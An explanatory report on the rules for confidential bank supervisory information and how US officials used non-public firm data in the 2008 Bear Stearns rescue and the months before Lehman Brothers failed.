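# Confidential supervisory information and the 2008 financial rescue decisions

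## What bank supervisors know, who may see it and what powers they held in 2008

During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, a small group of American officials decided which failing financial firms the government would rescue, often within a weekend. They worked at the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the country's central bank), the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Weinberg describes the main cases in *Support for Specific Institutions*. In March 2008 the Fed helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, an investment bank. In September the officials looked for a private rescue of Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, but found none. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and the Fed lent to the insurer AIG a day later. The government then promised support to two of the largest commercial banks, Citigroup in November and Bank of America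 in January 2009.

The officials relied on facts about these firms that the public could not see and most of Congress did not see. A firm that borrows from day to day can survive only while its lenders expect it to, so an official who announced that it was running out of cash might cause its collapse. But secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking whether the officials had read the figures correctly or treated similar firms alike.

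### Runs, liquidity and solvency

Banks borrow money they must repay soon and invest it in loans and securities that take years to pay out. The investment banks of 2008 did much the same, but relied on short-term loans from other firms instead of deposits. A run starts when many depositors or lenders want their money back at once. Because the firm pays whoever asks first, even a lender who thinks the firm is sound has reason to withdraw if others seem about to.

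A firm is liquid if it has the cash to pay what is due now, and solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts. An example of an invented firm, with figures in billions of dollars, shows how a run can turn a shortage of cash into insolvency.

| What it owns | $bn | How it pays for it | $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Loans due tomorrow | 60 |
| Mortgage securities | 90 | Long-term debt | 35 |
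| | | Shareholders' capital | 5 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The firm is solvent, with assets worth $5 billion more than its debts. If lenders refuse to renew $30 billion of the loans, it pays out its $10 billion of cash and must raise the other $20 billion by selling securities quickly. If those sales bring only 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell securities carried at $25 billion, and the $5 billion loss uses up all its capital. If lenders refuse to renew all $60 billion, it must sell securities carried at $62.5 billion to raise $50 billion, which leaves $27.5 billion of assets against $35 billion of long-term debt.

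A central bank can stop this by lending the firm $50 billion with the securities as collateral, which the lender may keep or sell if the borrower does not repay. The firm can then pay everyone who withdraws money without selling anything. Even if the firm fails, the central bank gets its money back as long as the securities eventually sell for $50 billion.

The 90 in the table is an estimate, and if it is too high by 6 percent, the firm was insolvent before any run began. In 2008 many mortgage securities had almost stopped trading, so there was no market price to check the estimate against. Officials with access to a firm's accounts could count its cash, but to decide whether it was solvent they had to judge future prices, and informed people's estimates could differ by billions.

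### Confidential supervisory information

Congress and the agencies write banking rules in public, but supervision, the continuing examination of individual banks, "happens behind closed doors", as the banking lawyer Tahyar (2019) told the Senate Banking Committee. The legal term for the material it produces is confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) apply the term to non-public information "created or obtained in furtherance of the Board's supervisory, investigatory, or enforcement activities" concerning an institution that the Fed supervises, and to anything derived from it. (The Board is the Fed's governing body in Washington. Twelve regional Reserve Banks do much of the daily work, and New York's is the most important for this report.) The term includes examination reports, supervisors' assessments and their letters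 to a bank, as well as any passage in a document that would reveal such material, no matter who holds the document.

A bank's ordinary business records are not confidential supervisory information when held in the bank's own files, but the Fed's copies of them are.

In 2008 an older rule applied, the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Regarding Availability of Information* (1997). Its definition of confidential supervisory information included examination and inspection reports, confidential operating and condition reports, information derived from them, and information the Fed gathered in investigations and enforcement. Another category, loosely worded, covered any documents prepared by or for the Fed, another financial supervisor or a supervised institution.

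*Transparency and Confidentiality in the Post Financial Crisis World* (Nazareth and Tahyar, 2011) quotes from one such report, on Franklin National Bank, which failed in 1974. The examiner called the bank's condition extremely poor and wrote, "Bank's liquidity position is considered hazardous by this examiner". The examiner added that the bank would be hard pressed to meet a substantial decline in deposits. A depositor who read that in a newspaper would have had good reason to withdraw money, which would have contributed to such a decline.

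Examiners also summarize their findings in a CAMELS rating, which runs from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). The name stands for six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (FFIEC 2026, the council through which bank regulators set common examination standards). Supervisors rate each component and the bank as a whole. They disclose the ratings to the bank but not to the public.

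A bank may not announce its own supervisory grade without permission, even if the grade is good. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, confidential supervisory information "remains the property of the Board", and a bank needs written permission from the Fed's General Counsel to publish any of it. When the Fed revised the rule, one commenter proposed letting banks decide for themselves what to disclose about their own business and condition. The Federal Reserve (2020) refused, saying this would conflict with the law on public records and with the need for candour between banks and examiners. Letting strong banks publish their grades would also expose weaker ones, because once every bank with a 1 or a 2 had done so, depositors would infer that the remaining banks had worse grades.

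The agencies' claim to own supervisory information is older than its legal basis. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, trace the claim back at least to 1943, when it covered only examination reports. In 1974 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, tied unauthorised disclosure to the criminal statute on theft of government property, without explaining why the statute applied. The agencies later extended the claim to nearly everything that supervision produces. *Kelly v. United States*, a 2020 Supreme Court decision, weakened the claim by separating what the government owns from what it only regulates. A district court had already found, in a case about an FDIC employee who copied banks' confidential plans for their own failure, that the agency lost only the thumb drives.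 Prosecutors moved to drop that case after *Kelly*. Because *Kelly* came later, bankers in 2008 still faced the threat of prosecution.

### Who may see it

The Federal Reserve rule lets a bank's directors, officers and employees see confidential supervisory information when business requires it, and its outside lawyers and auditors when their work does. The Fed may share the information with other bank supervisors for supervisory purposes. Any other agency must write to the Fed's General Counsel, state its legal purpose and promise to keep the information confidential. Someone seeking it for a private lawsuit must show a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality, and a banker who receives a subpoena for it must "respectfully decline" and inform the Fed. The Treasury Secretary had a great deal to decide in 2008, but even the Secretary has no access without a waiver or a special arrangement,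 as Gannon and colleagues point out.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 8 exempts matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that an agency responsible for financial institutions prepares, commissions or uses. Courts have mostly read it broadly. In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to confine it to reports on a bank's soundness and applied it to papers about compliance with a consumer-lending law. Nazareth and Tahyar find a few district courts that limited the exemption, including one in a case about waivers linked to grazing permits that ranchers had pledged for loans, but they conclude that the weight of authority favors the broad reading.

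FOIA's exemptions do not authorize an agency to withhold anything from Congress, which can request documents, subpoena them or send in auditors from the Government Accountability Office. A bank, however, could not voluntarily give a senator its examination report without risking prosecution. When a rescue is decided over a weekend, the right to request documents is also of little use to legislators who do not know the documents exist.

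### The argument over secrecy

The 1978 court found two purposes behind Exemption 8. Congress had feared that frank assessments of a bank, once public, would set off unwarranted runs, and it had wanted bankers to be open with their examiners. Examiners can compel a bank to hand over its books, but they cannot compel what an association of New York banks, in a 1995 court brief that Nazareth and Tahyar quote, called the "frank judgments, predictions and even hunches" of the people who know the bank best. Bankers will keep these to themselves if they expect them to appear in the press. This claim is plausible, but it rests largely on what bankers and supervisors report about their own behaviour, and both have an interest in privacy.

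Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, makes the opposing case in *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (Brookings, 2019). Conti-Brown argues that public accountability should balance the privacy of supervision but is "almost completely missing". Securities law requires companies to tell investors what matters to the value of their shares, but a bank must withhold adverse findings from them if its supervisors insist. Agency lawyers have refused historians access to records more than a century old, and agencies have deliberately destroyed other records.

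Gannon and colleagues go further and argue that secrecy regularly protects the supervisors themselves. If an examiner missed a problem, or found it and did nothing, the evidence is in a file that the examiner's own agency controls. Tahyar had defended confidentiality with Nazareth in 2011. Tahyar's law firm advises many of the largest banks, and banks have their own reasons to want examiners' failures made public. But Steele, a former Treasury official, also argues that secrecy protects supervisors, and the three writers say they seldom agree on policy. They would still keep trade secrets and national security information confidential.

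Much of the disagreement shrinks if records are released after a delay. The danger of a run is acute during a crisis and gone once the bank has failed or recovered. A federal judge gave litigants the Franklin National reports in 1979, five years after the collapse, because no other record of the bank's decline was as good. In the Brookings essay, Conti-Brown suggests, as one option, releasing everything after a lag, as the Fed already does with its monetary policy deliberations after five years. Nazareth and Tahyar thought the Fed was right to publish its crisis lending records eventually, but seriously doubted that publishing them during the panic would have helped. The candour argument fades more slowly, since bankers talking to an examiner today may worry about what becomes public in ten years. It supports a longer delay, though hardly a permanent one. In 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed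 to ease the release of records once they are 25 years old, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), though the OCC repeated in *Bank Supervision* (2026) that effective supervision depends on candour.

### Who supervised whom in 2008

American supervision followed a firm's legal form rather than the risk it posed. Several agencies could each be responsible for part of one group.

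| Firm | Supervisor in 2008 | The Fed's position |
|---|---|---|
| Parent companies of banks, such as Citigroup, Bank of America and Wachovia | The Fed | Supervisor |
| Nationally chartered banks inside those groups | OCC, with the FDIC as deposit insurer | Supervisor of the parent |
| State-chartered banks | State regulator, with the Fed or the FDIC | Supervisor of those that had joined the Federal Reserve System |
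| Washington Mutual, a savings bank | Office of Thrift Supervision, with the FDIC as deposit insurer | Not its supervisor |
| Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): the brokerage subsidiaries by law, the whole group under a voluntary programme | Not their supervisor |
| AIG's parent company | Office of Thrift Supervision, because AIG owned a savings bank | Not its supervisor |
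| AIG's insurance companies | State insurance regulators | Not their supervisor |

The SEC had opened its voluntary programme to the large investment banks in 2004. They joined mainly because European Union rules required any financial group operating there to have a supervisor for the whole group, and the SEC's programme met that requirement. AIG's trouble came from a subsidiary that had sold insurance-like contracts on mortgage debt. The subsidiary was itself unregulated, as Weinberg notes, so the only federal agency with a view of it was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised the parent company.

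The Fed did not supervise Bear Stearns, Lehman or AIG, so much of what it knew about them was not confidential supervisory information in the strict sense. It learned about them by lending, by brokering deals or through phone calls. A wider term, non-public firm data, covers both this material and supervisory information. The source affected the quality of the information, because examiners return year after year and can insist on answers, whereas a lender called in during a crisis relies on what the firm hands over and has little time to check it.

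The legal boundary of confidential supervisory information was still unclear. Read literally, the loose final category of the 1997 rule could cover the Fed's own memoranda about a firm it did not supervise. Facts about such a firm could also become protected by passing through a supervised bank. As Bear Stearns was failing, the Fed collected figures from the banks it supervised on how much they stood to lose and what they had done to limit the damage. It later withheld the amounts and the banks' names under Exemption 8. Nazareth and Tahyar report that a federal court upheld this in 2010, although the Fed had not tied the figures to a particular examination report. Where Exemption 8 did not fit, the Fed could still invoke the exemptions for confidential business information and internal deliberation, so the distinction made little practical difference to the public in 2008.

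### The two emergency powers

In normal times the Fed lends to banks and other deposit-takers. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1932, also let it lend to any individual, partnership or corporation in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2008, the section required at least five members of the Fed's Board to vote in favour. The Board has seven seats, but vacancies left it with five members or fewer for much of that year. An amendment passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 allowed the members who could be reached, if there were at least two, to approve a loan unanimously when it could not wait for the others. They had to find that the loan was necessary to prevent or limit serious harm to the economy or the financial system.

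The Reserve Bank making the loan also needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks, and the loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of that Reserve Bank. The security requirement mattered most, but the statute set no minimum ratio of collateral to loan and no method of valuing the collateral. It also did not expressly require the borrower to be solvent or the Treasury to approve. (Since 2010 the Fed has needed the Treasury Secretary's approval and may lend only through programmes with broad eligibility.) In the invented example above, the Fed would have had to decide whether the securities would cover $50 billion. That decision would have depended on the judgement of officials who had the firm's figures, and the public could not have repeated their assessment.

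The other power applied only to banks and savings institutions with insured deposits. Since 1991 the FDIC has had to deal with a failing one in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually means that large depositors and bondholders take losses. The systemic risk exception lifts that duty. In 2008 it worked as follows:

1. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's Board each recommended the exception in writing.
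2. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, determined that the cheapest course would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability", and that the proposed help would avoid or reduce them.
3. The FDIC could then give help that the least-cost rule would otherwise have forbidden, and had to recover any loss to its fund through a special charge on insured banks.

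The Secretary also had to document the decision and notify the House and Senate banking committees, and the Government Accountability Office had to review it afterwards. Section 13(3) required no comparable review. Both boards and the Secretary had to agree before the FDIC could depart from the least costly course for even a modest-sized bank, while the Fed's Board and one Reserve Bank could lend to a firm of any size. Nobody had used the exception before the autumn of 2008.

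Neither power allowed the government to take over an investment bank or an insurance group and wind it down, as the FDIC could do with a bank. Until Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a $700 billion rescue fund, on 3 October 2008, the Treasury also had no general fund for putting capital into failing firms. When Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG ran short of cash, officials could look for a private buyer or private lenders, have the Fed lend against collateral, or let the firm go bankrupt.

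## Bear Stearns, March 2008

In March 2008 Bear Stearns had assets of nearly $400 billion. Many were mortgage securities, and Bear paid for them largely with money it borrowed from day to day. Much of this borrowing was tri-party repo. In a repo, a borrower sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back, often the next morning, so the securities serve as collateral. In a tri-party repo, a clearing bank holds the securities and passes the cash from lender to borrower. JPMorgan Chase was Bear's clearing bank. Because collateral backed the loans, banks and regulators expected lenders to keep lending even to a firm in trouble.

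### A week of withdrawals

The SEC said its staff had checked Bear's capital and cash every day since two hedge funds managed by the firm collapsed in June 2007. Nobody else in government had figures nearly as good. Four days after Bear's sale, the SEC's chairman published the size of the firm's liquidity pool in *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (Cox, 2008). The pool consisted of cash and easily sold securities that the parent company could use freely.

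| Day | Liquidity pool ($bn) | Adjusted for the customer protection rule ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10 March | 18.1 | 15.1 |
| Tuesday 11 March | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| Wednesday 12 March | 12.4 | not given |
| Thursday 13 March | 2 | not given |

The rule in the last column requires brokers to keep customers' money separate from their own. Bear's adjusted cash rose slightly from Monday to Tuesday, and its unadjusted total rose on Wednesday, before the firm lost $10 billion in a day.

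Traders had better warning than the daily totals could provide. They had heard that European institutions had stopped dealing with Bear, and some hedge funds were already moving their cash elsewhere. On Tuesday the Fed announced a programme to lend investment banks Treasury securities in exchange for mortgage securities, and an analyst told clients that Bear's problems might have prompted it. The same day, Cox said he was comfortable with the capital of Bear and the other big investment banks, according to the Washington Examiner.

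### Why sound capital did not prevent a run

Cox had grounds for saying so. At the end of February, Bear's capital ratio was an estimated 13.5 percent, against a standard of 10 percent. But that ratio compares capital with assets weighted by estimated risk, so assets the rules treat as safe count for little. Bear's capital was only about 3 percent of its total assets. Both percentages also depended on Bear's own valuation of its mortgage securities, and neither measured how much of its borrowing came due the next morning.

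The SEC had a separate liquidity test, which required each investment bank to hold enough cash to survive a year without unsecured loans. Bear's minimum was $5 billion, and it had more than three times as much on the Monday. Cox (2008) conceded in *Testimony Concerning Recent Events in the Credit Markets* that neither the SEC nor any other regulator had allowed for the loss of secured loans, even those backed by Treasury bonds. Since late 2006, Bear had been replacing unsecured borrowing with repo, a form of secured borrowing that the test treated as dependable. Bear's own planners were more cautious and had built a 60-day forecast that did not assume secured loans would always be available.

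Repo lenders had practical reasons to stop lending to Bear. Many were money market funds, which are not allowed to keep long-term securities. If they had taken Bear's collateral, they would have had to sell it immediately into a falling market. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *March to August 2008*, a chapter of its report to Congress, quotes William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, as saying that such lenders "tend to run rather than take the collateral".

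Cox concluded that Bear fell from "a lack of confidence, not a lack of capital", but his agency's auditors doubted this. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) notes that the yield on a recent ten-year Bear bond had risen from 3.62 to 4.60 percentage points above that of Treasury debt. Investors evidently thought the firm was getting weaker, and the auditors considered it "entirely possible" that thin capital had made lenders unwilling to lend. They did not try to prove what caused the collapse, and they took Bear's capital figures as given. Their account is still more convincing than Cox's, because a lender's confidence depends partly on how much the borrower can lose before its debts exceed its assets.

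The auditors also found that SEC staff had known for years about Bear's growing concentration in mortgages, its high leverage and its understaffed risk department, but had not made the firm address them. The staff behaved as though they had no mandate to demand more capital while Bear's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent. The passages on how that ratio had moved since 2006 and how far Bear had come to rely on secured loans are redacted in the published audit because the SEC considered them confidential. JPMorgan had owned Bear for months by then, so publishing them could hardly have started a run on it.

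### The night of 13 March

On Thursday evening, SEC staff told the Fed and the Treasury in a conference call that Bear expected to file for bankruptcy in the morning, and that the staff agreed it would have to. The New York Fed sent examiners to Bear's offices to look at its books, and at 5 a.m. the officials held another call to decide what to do. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, described the night to senators three weeks later in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (Geithner 2008).

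The examiners started with almost no information about Bear. A Yale case study of the loan, the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, reports that when a supervisor asked where Bear's offices were, Geithner's chief of staff answered, "I don't know. Google it." Banks that may borrow from the Fed pledge collateral in advance, so its staff know what they would be lending against. Bear had pledged none, and a senior New York Fed official recalled that "we'd never seen their collateral."

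The New York Fed therefore began with what it could estimate quickly, which was the shortfall Bear's failure would leave in the payments system and the collateral Bear could offer. Its staff also found that if Bear failed, many institutions would owe large sums on credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a firm's default. This was evidence of the damage a bankruptcy would do, but it did not establish whether Bear was solvent. Alan Schwartz, Bear's chief executive, told his board that night that the problem was liquidity, not solvency, and the Fed had no time to check.

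Officials relied heavily on JPMorgan to value the collateral, much of which it already held as Bear's clearing bank. JPMorgan set the discounts, and New York Fed supervisors reviewed them. JPMorgan knew the securities best, but it also stood to lose heavily if Bear failed during a working day, because it lent to Bear from the morning, when overnight repos were repaid, until the evening, when new ones began. Dudley and Meg McConnell, a close adviser to Geithner, opposed making the loan.

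### The Friday loan and the vote

Geithner had told his lawyers to find a way to lend to Bear within hours. They found one in the Doomsday Book, the New York Fed's binder on emergency powers. The Fed would lend to JPMorgan, which could borrow in the ordinary way because it was a bank, and JPMorgan would lend the same money to Bear. JPMorgan would not risk its own funds, so the loan was non-recourse to JPMorgan. If Bear defaulted, the Fed could take the collateral and pursue Bear for the rest, but not JPMorgan. The Fed's Board decided that a loan backed only by a non-bank's assets had to be made under section 13(3), which the Fed had not used to lend since the Great Depression.

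Fewer than five governors were available that morning, so the Board relied on the 2001 amendment, which required a unanimous vote. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced in a two-sentence press release that the Board had "voted unanimously", but did not mention that a single dissent would have blocked the loan. The Fed kept the minutes confidential until 27 June. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 April, Senator Richard Shelby was still describing section 13(3) as requiring five governors' approval (*Financial Regulators*, 2010). His larger complaint was that the Fed could use this power alone, although it could not act alone in an exceptional bank rescue.

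The Fed's lawyers read "secured to the satisfaction" to mean that officials must reasonably expect full repayment. By the end of Friday the Fed had lent $12.9 billion against securities worth $13.8 billion, so the securities could lose 6.5 percent of their value and still cover the loan. In private, officials were less sure that the loan was safe. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson that he would go ahead only if the Treasury protected the Fed from losses. Paulson said he was "prepared to do anything", and President Bush gave his approval, but the Treasury never provided a guarantee. Geithner later wrote that "in reality, we'd be taking some risk".

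JPMorgan announced the loan just before 9 a.m., saying it would last for "an initial period of up to 28 days" but not giving its size. Bear's shares rose about 10 percent and then fell nearly 40 percent within half an hour of the market's opening. The SEC (2008) said that Bear had "a substantial capital cushion" as of Tuesday, two days before most of the cash left. State Street, a bank that lent to Bear, refused to lend overnight even after Geithner called to say the Fed stood behind the firm.

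Bear's executives believed they had four weeks to find a solution. The Board had authorised a loan of up to 28 days, but the loan documents covered only the weekend, and it remains unclear whether officials originally meant to renew the loan. At 6.30 p.m. Paulson and Geithner told Schwartz to find a buyer before markets opened on Monday.

The journalist William Cohan, whose history of the collapse the Yale study draws on, blames some of Friday's panic on officials revealing that Bear needed rescuing but not how much help it would get. More detail might have reduced the confusion, but State Street's refusal suggests it would not have saved the firm. The credit rating agency Standard & Poor's cut Bear's rating on Friday afternoon and called the loan a short-term solution to a longer-term problem. Bear repaid the loan on Monday with about $4 million in interest. The New York Fed later refused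 Yale researchers' FOIA request for the loan documents.

### The sale and Maiden Lane

Several firms looked at Bear over the weekend, but only JPMorgan was willing to buy it and guarantee its short-term debts. On Sunday morning JPMorgan's executives told the New York Fed that they had become much more worried about Bear's risks. They would not go ahead with the purchase without help financing a portfolio of mostly mortgage-related assets, which Bear itself valued at about $30 billion. JPMorgan knew Bear better than any other bidder did, so its concern was a warning about the portfolio's quality, though a buyer seeking public money also has an interest in sounding worried.

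The Board met at 3.45 that afternoon. Five governors, two of them by telephone, voted for a non-recourse loan of up to $30 billion, according to the minutes (Federal Reserve, 2008). The governors also let JPMorgan leave a declining portion of Bear's assets out of its capital ratios for 18 months. JPMorgan then announced that it would pay $2 a share for Bear. The shares had closed just below $30 on Friday and had peaked at $168 a year earlier.

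The weekend agreement had faults, which Geithner called "infirmities". JPMorgan had guaranteed Bear's obligations without being certain that the merger would go through. On 24 March the parties signed a revised deal that raised the price to $10 a share, made the guarantee more precise and gave JPMorgan firmer assurance that it would get the company. IB Interview Questions' *JPMorgan's $2-a-Share Bear Stearns Deal the Fed Forced*, a page on a careers website, attributes the higher price to a drafting error in JPMorgan's merger agreement. The New York Fed used the same negotiations to make JPMorgan take the first $1 billion of any loss on the portfolio.

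The Fed could lend but had no authority to take a stake in Bear Stearns or JPMorgan. It therefore created a company, Maiden Lane LLC, which borrowed about $29 billion from the New York Fed and about $1 billion from JPMorgan to buy a portfolio of Bear Stearns assets. Maiden Lane would repay JPMorgan only after repaying the Fed, so, leaving out interest and costs, JPMorgan would bear roughly the first $1 billion of any losses and the Fed would bear the rest.

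| Proceeds from the assets ($bn) | Fed's loss on the 16 March terms ($bn) | JPMorgan's loss on the 24 March terms ($bn) | Fed's loss on the 24 March terms ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 29.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The new terms protected the Fed against a fall of about 3.3 percent in the assets' value, roughly half the margin on Friday's loan. Geithner told the senators that time was perhaps the more important protection, since the Fed could wait up to ten years to sell. Any loss would have reduced the profits the Fed passes to the Treasury, so the public would have borne it indirectly. Paulson acknowledged this in a letter to Geithner. Treasury lawyers had concluded that a formal guarantee would need an act of Congress.

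The Fed got its money back. IB Interview Questions puts the public's net gain at about $2.5 billion and says the company was wound down in 2012. The gain shows that a lender able to wait for years could recover the money, but nobody in March 2008 could have known that from a valuation by the failing firm. The Fed used the same structure for AIG in autumn 2008.

### A lender inside the investment banks

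At the same Sunday meeting, the governors created the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), which opened the next morning. Primary dealers are the firms that trade securities directly with the New York Fed, and they included the four remaining big investment banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers. Primary dealers could now borrow overnight from the Fed against a broad range of investment-grade securities, at the rate banks paid. If repo lenders refused to renew their loans, a dealer could borrow from the Fed instead of selling its securities in a hurry. The Congressional Research Service (2008) called this a major departure, because previously only deposit-taking institutions could routinely borrow from the Fed.

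The Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF) came too late for Bear. Senator Christopher Dodd, who supported the rescue, asked whether Bear would have survived if the Fed had acted sooner, and noted that the Fed's vice chairman had rejected the idea before his committee two weeks earlier. Dealers were wary of using the facility because other lenders might take it as a sign of distress, and by late July the dealers had stopped borrowing. The facility's existence still helped, and at a June meeting a Fed official reported that many of Lehman's lenders cited it as a critical reason for keeping their credit lines open (Federal Reserve, 2008).

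The New York Fed now had four large potential borrowers that it did not supervise, and it placed two on-site monitors in each. In *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter 2010), its general counsel told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the monitors were there because the New York Fed, as a lender, "wanted to know our new borrowers better", and that the SEC remained the supervisor. This was a convenient thing to say after Lehman's bankruptcy, but the Fed's vice chairman had defined the job just as narrowly in June 2008. The monitors were to make sure that the firms would repay the Fed, and that they kept improving their cash positions and financial strength instead of coming to depend on its credit.

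The second task is hard to tell apart from supervision, and in April 2008 Geithner called the monitors "examiners" sent to assess the firms' financial condition. But a lender and a supervisor differ in their powers and in their accountability for a failure. A bank supervisor can order a firm to raise capital or cut its risks, and is held accountable if the firm fails anyway. A lender can refuse credit or ask for more collateral, but refusing credit to a weak investment bank might start the run that the PDCF was meant to prevent. So the New York Fed could see a firm weakening, as it soon did at Lehman, and still regard the remedy as the responsibility of the SEC, which had only a voluntary programme with a staff of about 25.

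Fed and SEC staff worked together on new stress tests, including two named "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light", which estimated how much cash each firm would lack if its repo lenders withdrew. Both agencies had equal access to the data, but each later said that the other had withheld its conclusions for months. Cox told the commission that the Fed had feared the firms would be less open if they expected it to pass information to the SEC's enforcement lawyers. The agencies signed an information-sharing agreement in July. In September Cox shut down the voluntary programme. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* quotes his statement that "voluntary regulation does not work".

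## Lehman Brothers, what officials knew and how they decided

After the sale of Bear Stearns, the heads of the Fed, the Treasury and the SEC all saw Lehman Brothers as the investment bank most likely to fail next. It held large amounts of property loans and mortgage securities and, like Bear, financed many of them with money that lenders could withdraw within days. Officials had six months to prepare and had monitors inside the firm. The *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers*, compiled by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, made public many of their emails, memos and test results from those months.

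### The June stress test

On 16 June Lehman confirmed a quarterly loss of $2.8 billion, its first since going public. Kirsten Harlow, a New York Fed monitor at the firm, told colleagues that there was no adverse news about its funding. Lehman had raised new capital and enlarged its liquidity pool from $34 billion to $45 billion. Within four days Harlow was reporting that four institutions had trading issues with Lehman, and that one of them, the French bank Natixis, was ending all its business with the firm. Citigroup had decided to cut the credit it gave Lehman for clearing and settling trades from about $20 billion to $10-12 billion. Lehman had also agreed to leave $2 billion in cash with Citigroup "in case of difficulties". A senior Fed supervisor in Washington replied, "this is not sounding good at all".

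On 25 June the New York Fed completed a stress test of Lehman's cash. The staff estimated that if Lehman lost all its unsecured borrowing and part of its secured borrowing, it would have to pay out $66 billion but could raise only $51 billion, leaving it $15 billion short. They traced the weakness to overnight commercial paper, which is unsecured short-term debt, and to overnight loans backed by assets that would be hard to sell. They also warned that a cut of one or two notches in Lehman's credit rating would force it to hand over much more collateral. They concluded that Lehman should improve its liquidity by $15 billion.

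This was the easier of two tests. In *The First Year* (2016), the legal scholar Kathryn Judge reconstructs the first thirteen months of the crisis from transcripts of Fed meetings and officials' memoirs. She reports that in May the Fed had the four investment banks assess how they would fare in a run like the one on Bear, and that none would have survived it. The Fed then weakened the scenario.

| Scenario | Who made the estimate | Result for Lehman |
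|---|---|---|
| A run as severe as Bear's | New York Fed | $84 billion short |
| A milder run | New York Fed | $15 billion short |
| A milder run | Lehman's risk managers | $13 billion to spare |

Lehman and the New York Fed were thus $28 billion apart on the milder run. Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told the commission that Lehman improved its liquidity in response to the tests, although nobody at the New York Fed thought it had enough for what came in September. Lehman's published figures give little support to the claim that its liquidity improved. The pool stood at $45 billion in June and $41 billion just before the firm failed. Courthouse News reports that Lehman did not disclose that more than $15 billion of the $41 billion was encumbered, which left less than $26 billion that the firm could freely use. Lehman could also have narrowed the gap by borrowing for longer periods,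 so that less debt came due at once, but it was still borrowing about $150 billion through tri-party repo in early September.

The test measured cash, not whether Lehman's assets were worth what the firm said. Arthur Angulo of the New York Fed told a policy meeting that June that his staff took the investment banks' figures for capital "at face value" and did no work of their own to check them. He suggested moving closer to the way the Fed supervised banks. Judge finds no sign that the Fed did so.

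### Two agencies and one liquidity figure

New York Fed monitors knew by August that Lehman's liquidity pool included collateral it had placed with its clearing banks. They subtracted that collateral when they assessed the firm, but they did not ask Lehman to correct the number it gave investors. One monitor later said that Lehman's reporting was a matter for the firm, the SEC and the public. SEC staff left a deposit at Citibank out of their own calculation but let Lehman keep counting it. Both agencies had a more accurate figure than Lehman's lenders did.

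Anton Valukas, the lawyer the bankruptcy court appointed to examine Lehman's collapse, blamed a "lack of cooperation" between the Fed and the SEC. He said the Fed lacked the authority to act and the SEC, which had it, "did not have the skill set", Courthouse News reports. The SEC seems to have accepted this division. The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) quotes Valukas's finding that after March 2008 the SEC left it to the New York Fed to devise tougher stress tests. Those tests showed problems that the SEC, not the New York Fed, could press Lehman to fix.

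Officials at the top of every agency had been concerned about Lehman since March. Valukas thought better communication would have raised concerns earlier, but it would more likely have given the agencies a single agreed figure for Lehman's usable cash and made it harder for each to leave the next step to another.

### Plans for a failure

In July two large money market funds, Federated and Dreyfus, stopped lending to Lehman through tri-party repo. Over the next ten days, Fed officials considered what they might do if others did the same.

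James McAndrews, a research director at the New York Fed, wrote on 12 July that the crucial question was whether anyone would buy Lehman. If so, the Fed could proceed as it had with Bear Stearns. If not, any loan would become "a permanent addition to the government's balance sheet", an outcome McAndrews compared to Northern Rock, the bank that the British government had nationalised in February. If the Treasury was reluctant to accept that, McAndrews proposed lending to Lehman's creditors instead and using public statements to try to limit the spread of the problem.

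Three days later William Dudley of the New York Fed proposed a version of Maiden Lane. A new company would take over $60 billion of Lehman's hard-to-sell assets, funded by $5 billion from Lehman and a $55 billion loan from the Fed. Lehman could then avoid selling those assets quickly at prices that might make it insolvent, and a "clean" Lehman could survive or find a buyer. Lehman's $5 billion would have covered losses of up to 8.3 percent of the assets' value, compared with the 3.3 percent that JPMorgan covered for Bear's assets. But the loan would have been nearly twice as large as the one for Bear, and Lehman had not yet run short of cash. The plan was not adopted, and neither was Lehman's own proposal to become a bank holding company supervised by the Fed. Geithner called Lehman's proposal "gimmicky", according to *September 2008*, the commission's chapter on the bankruptcy.

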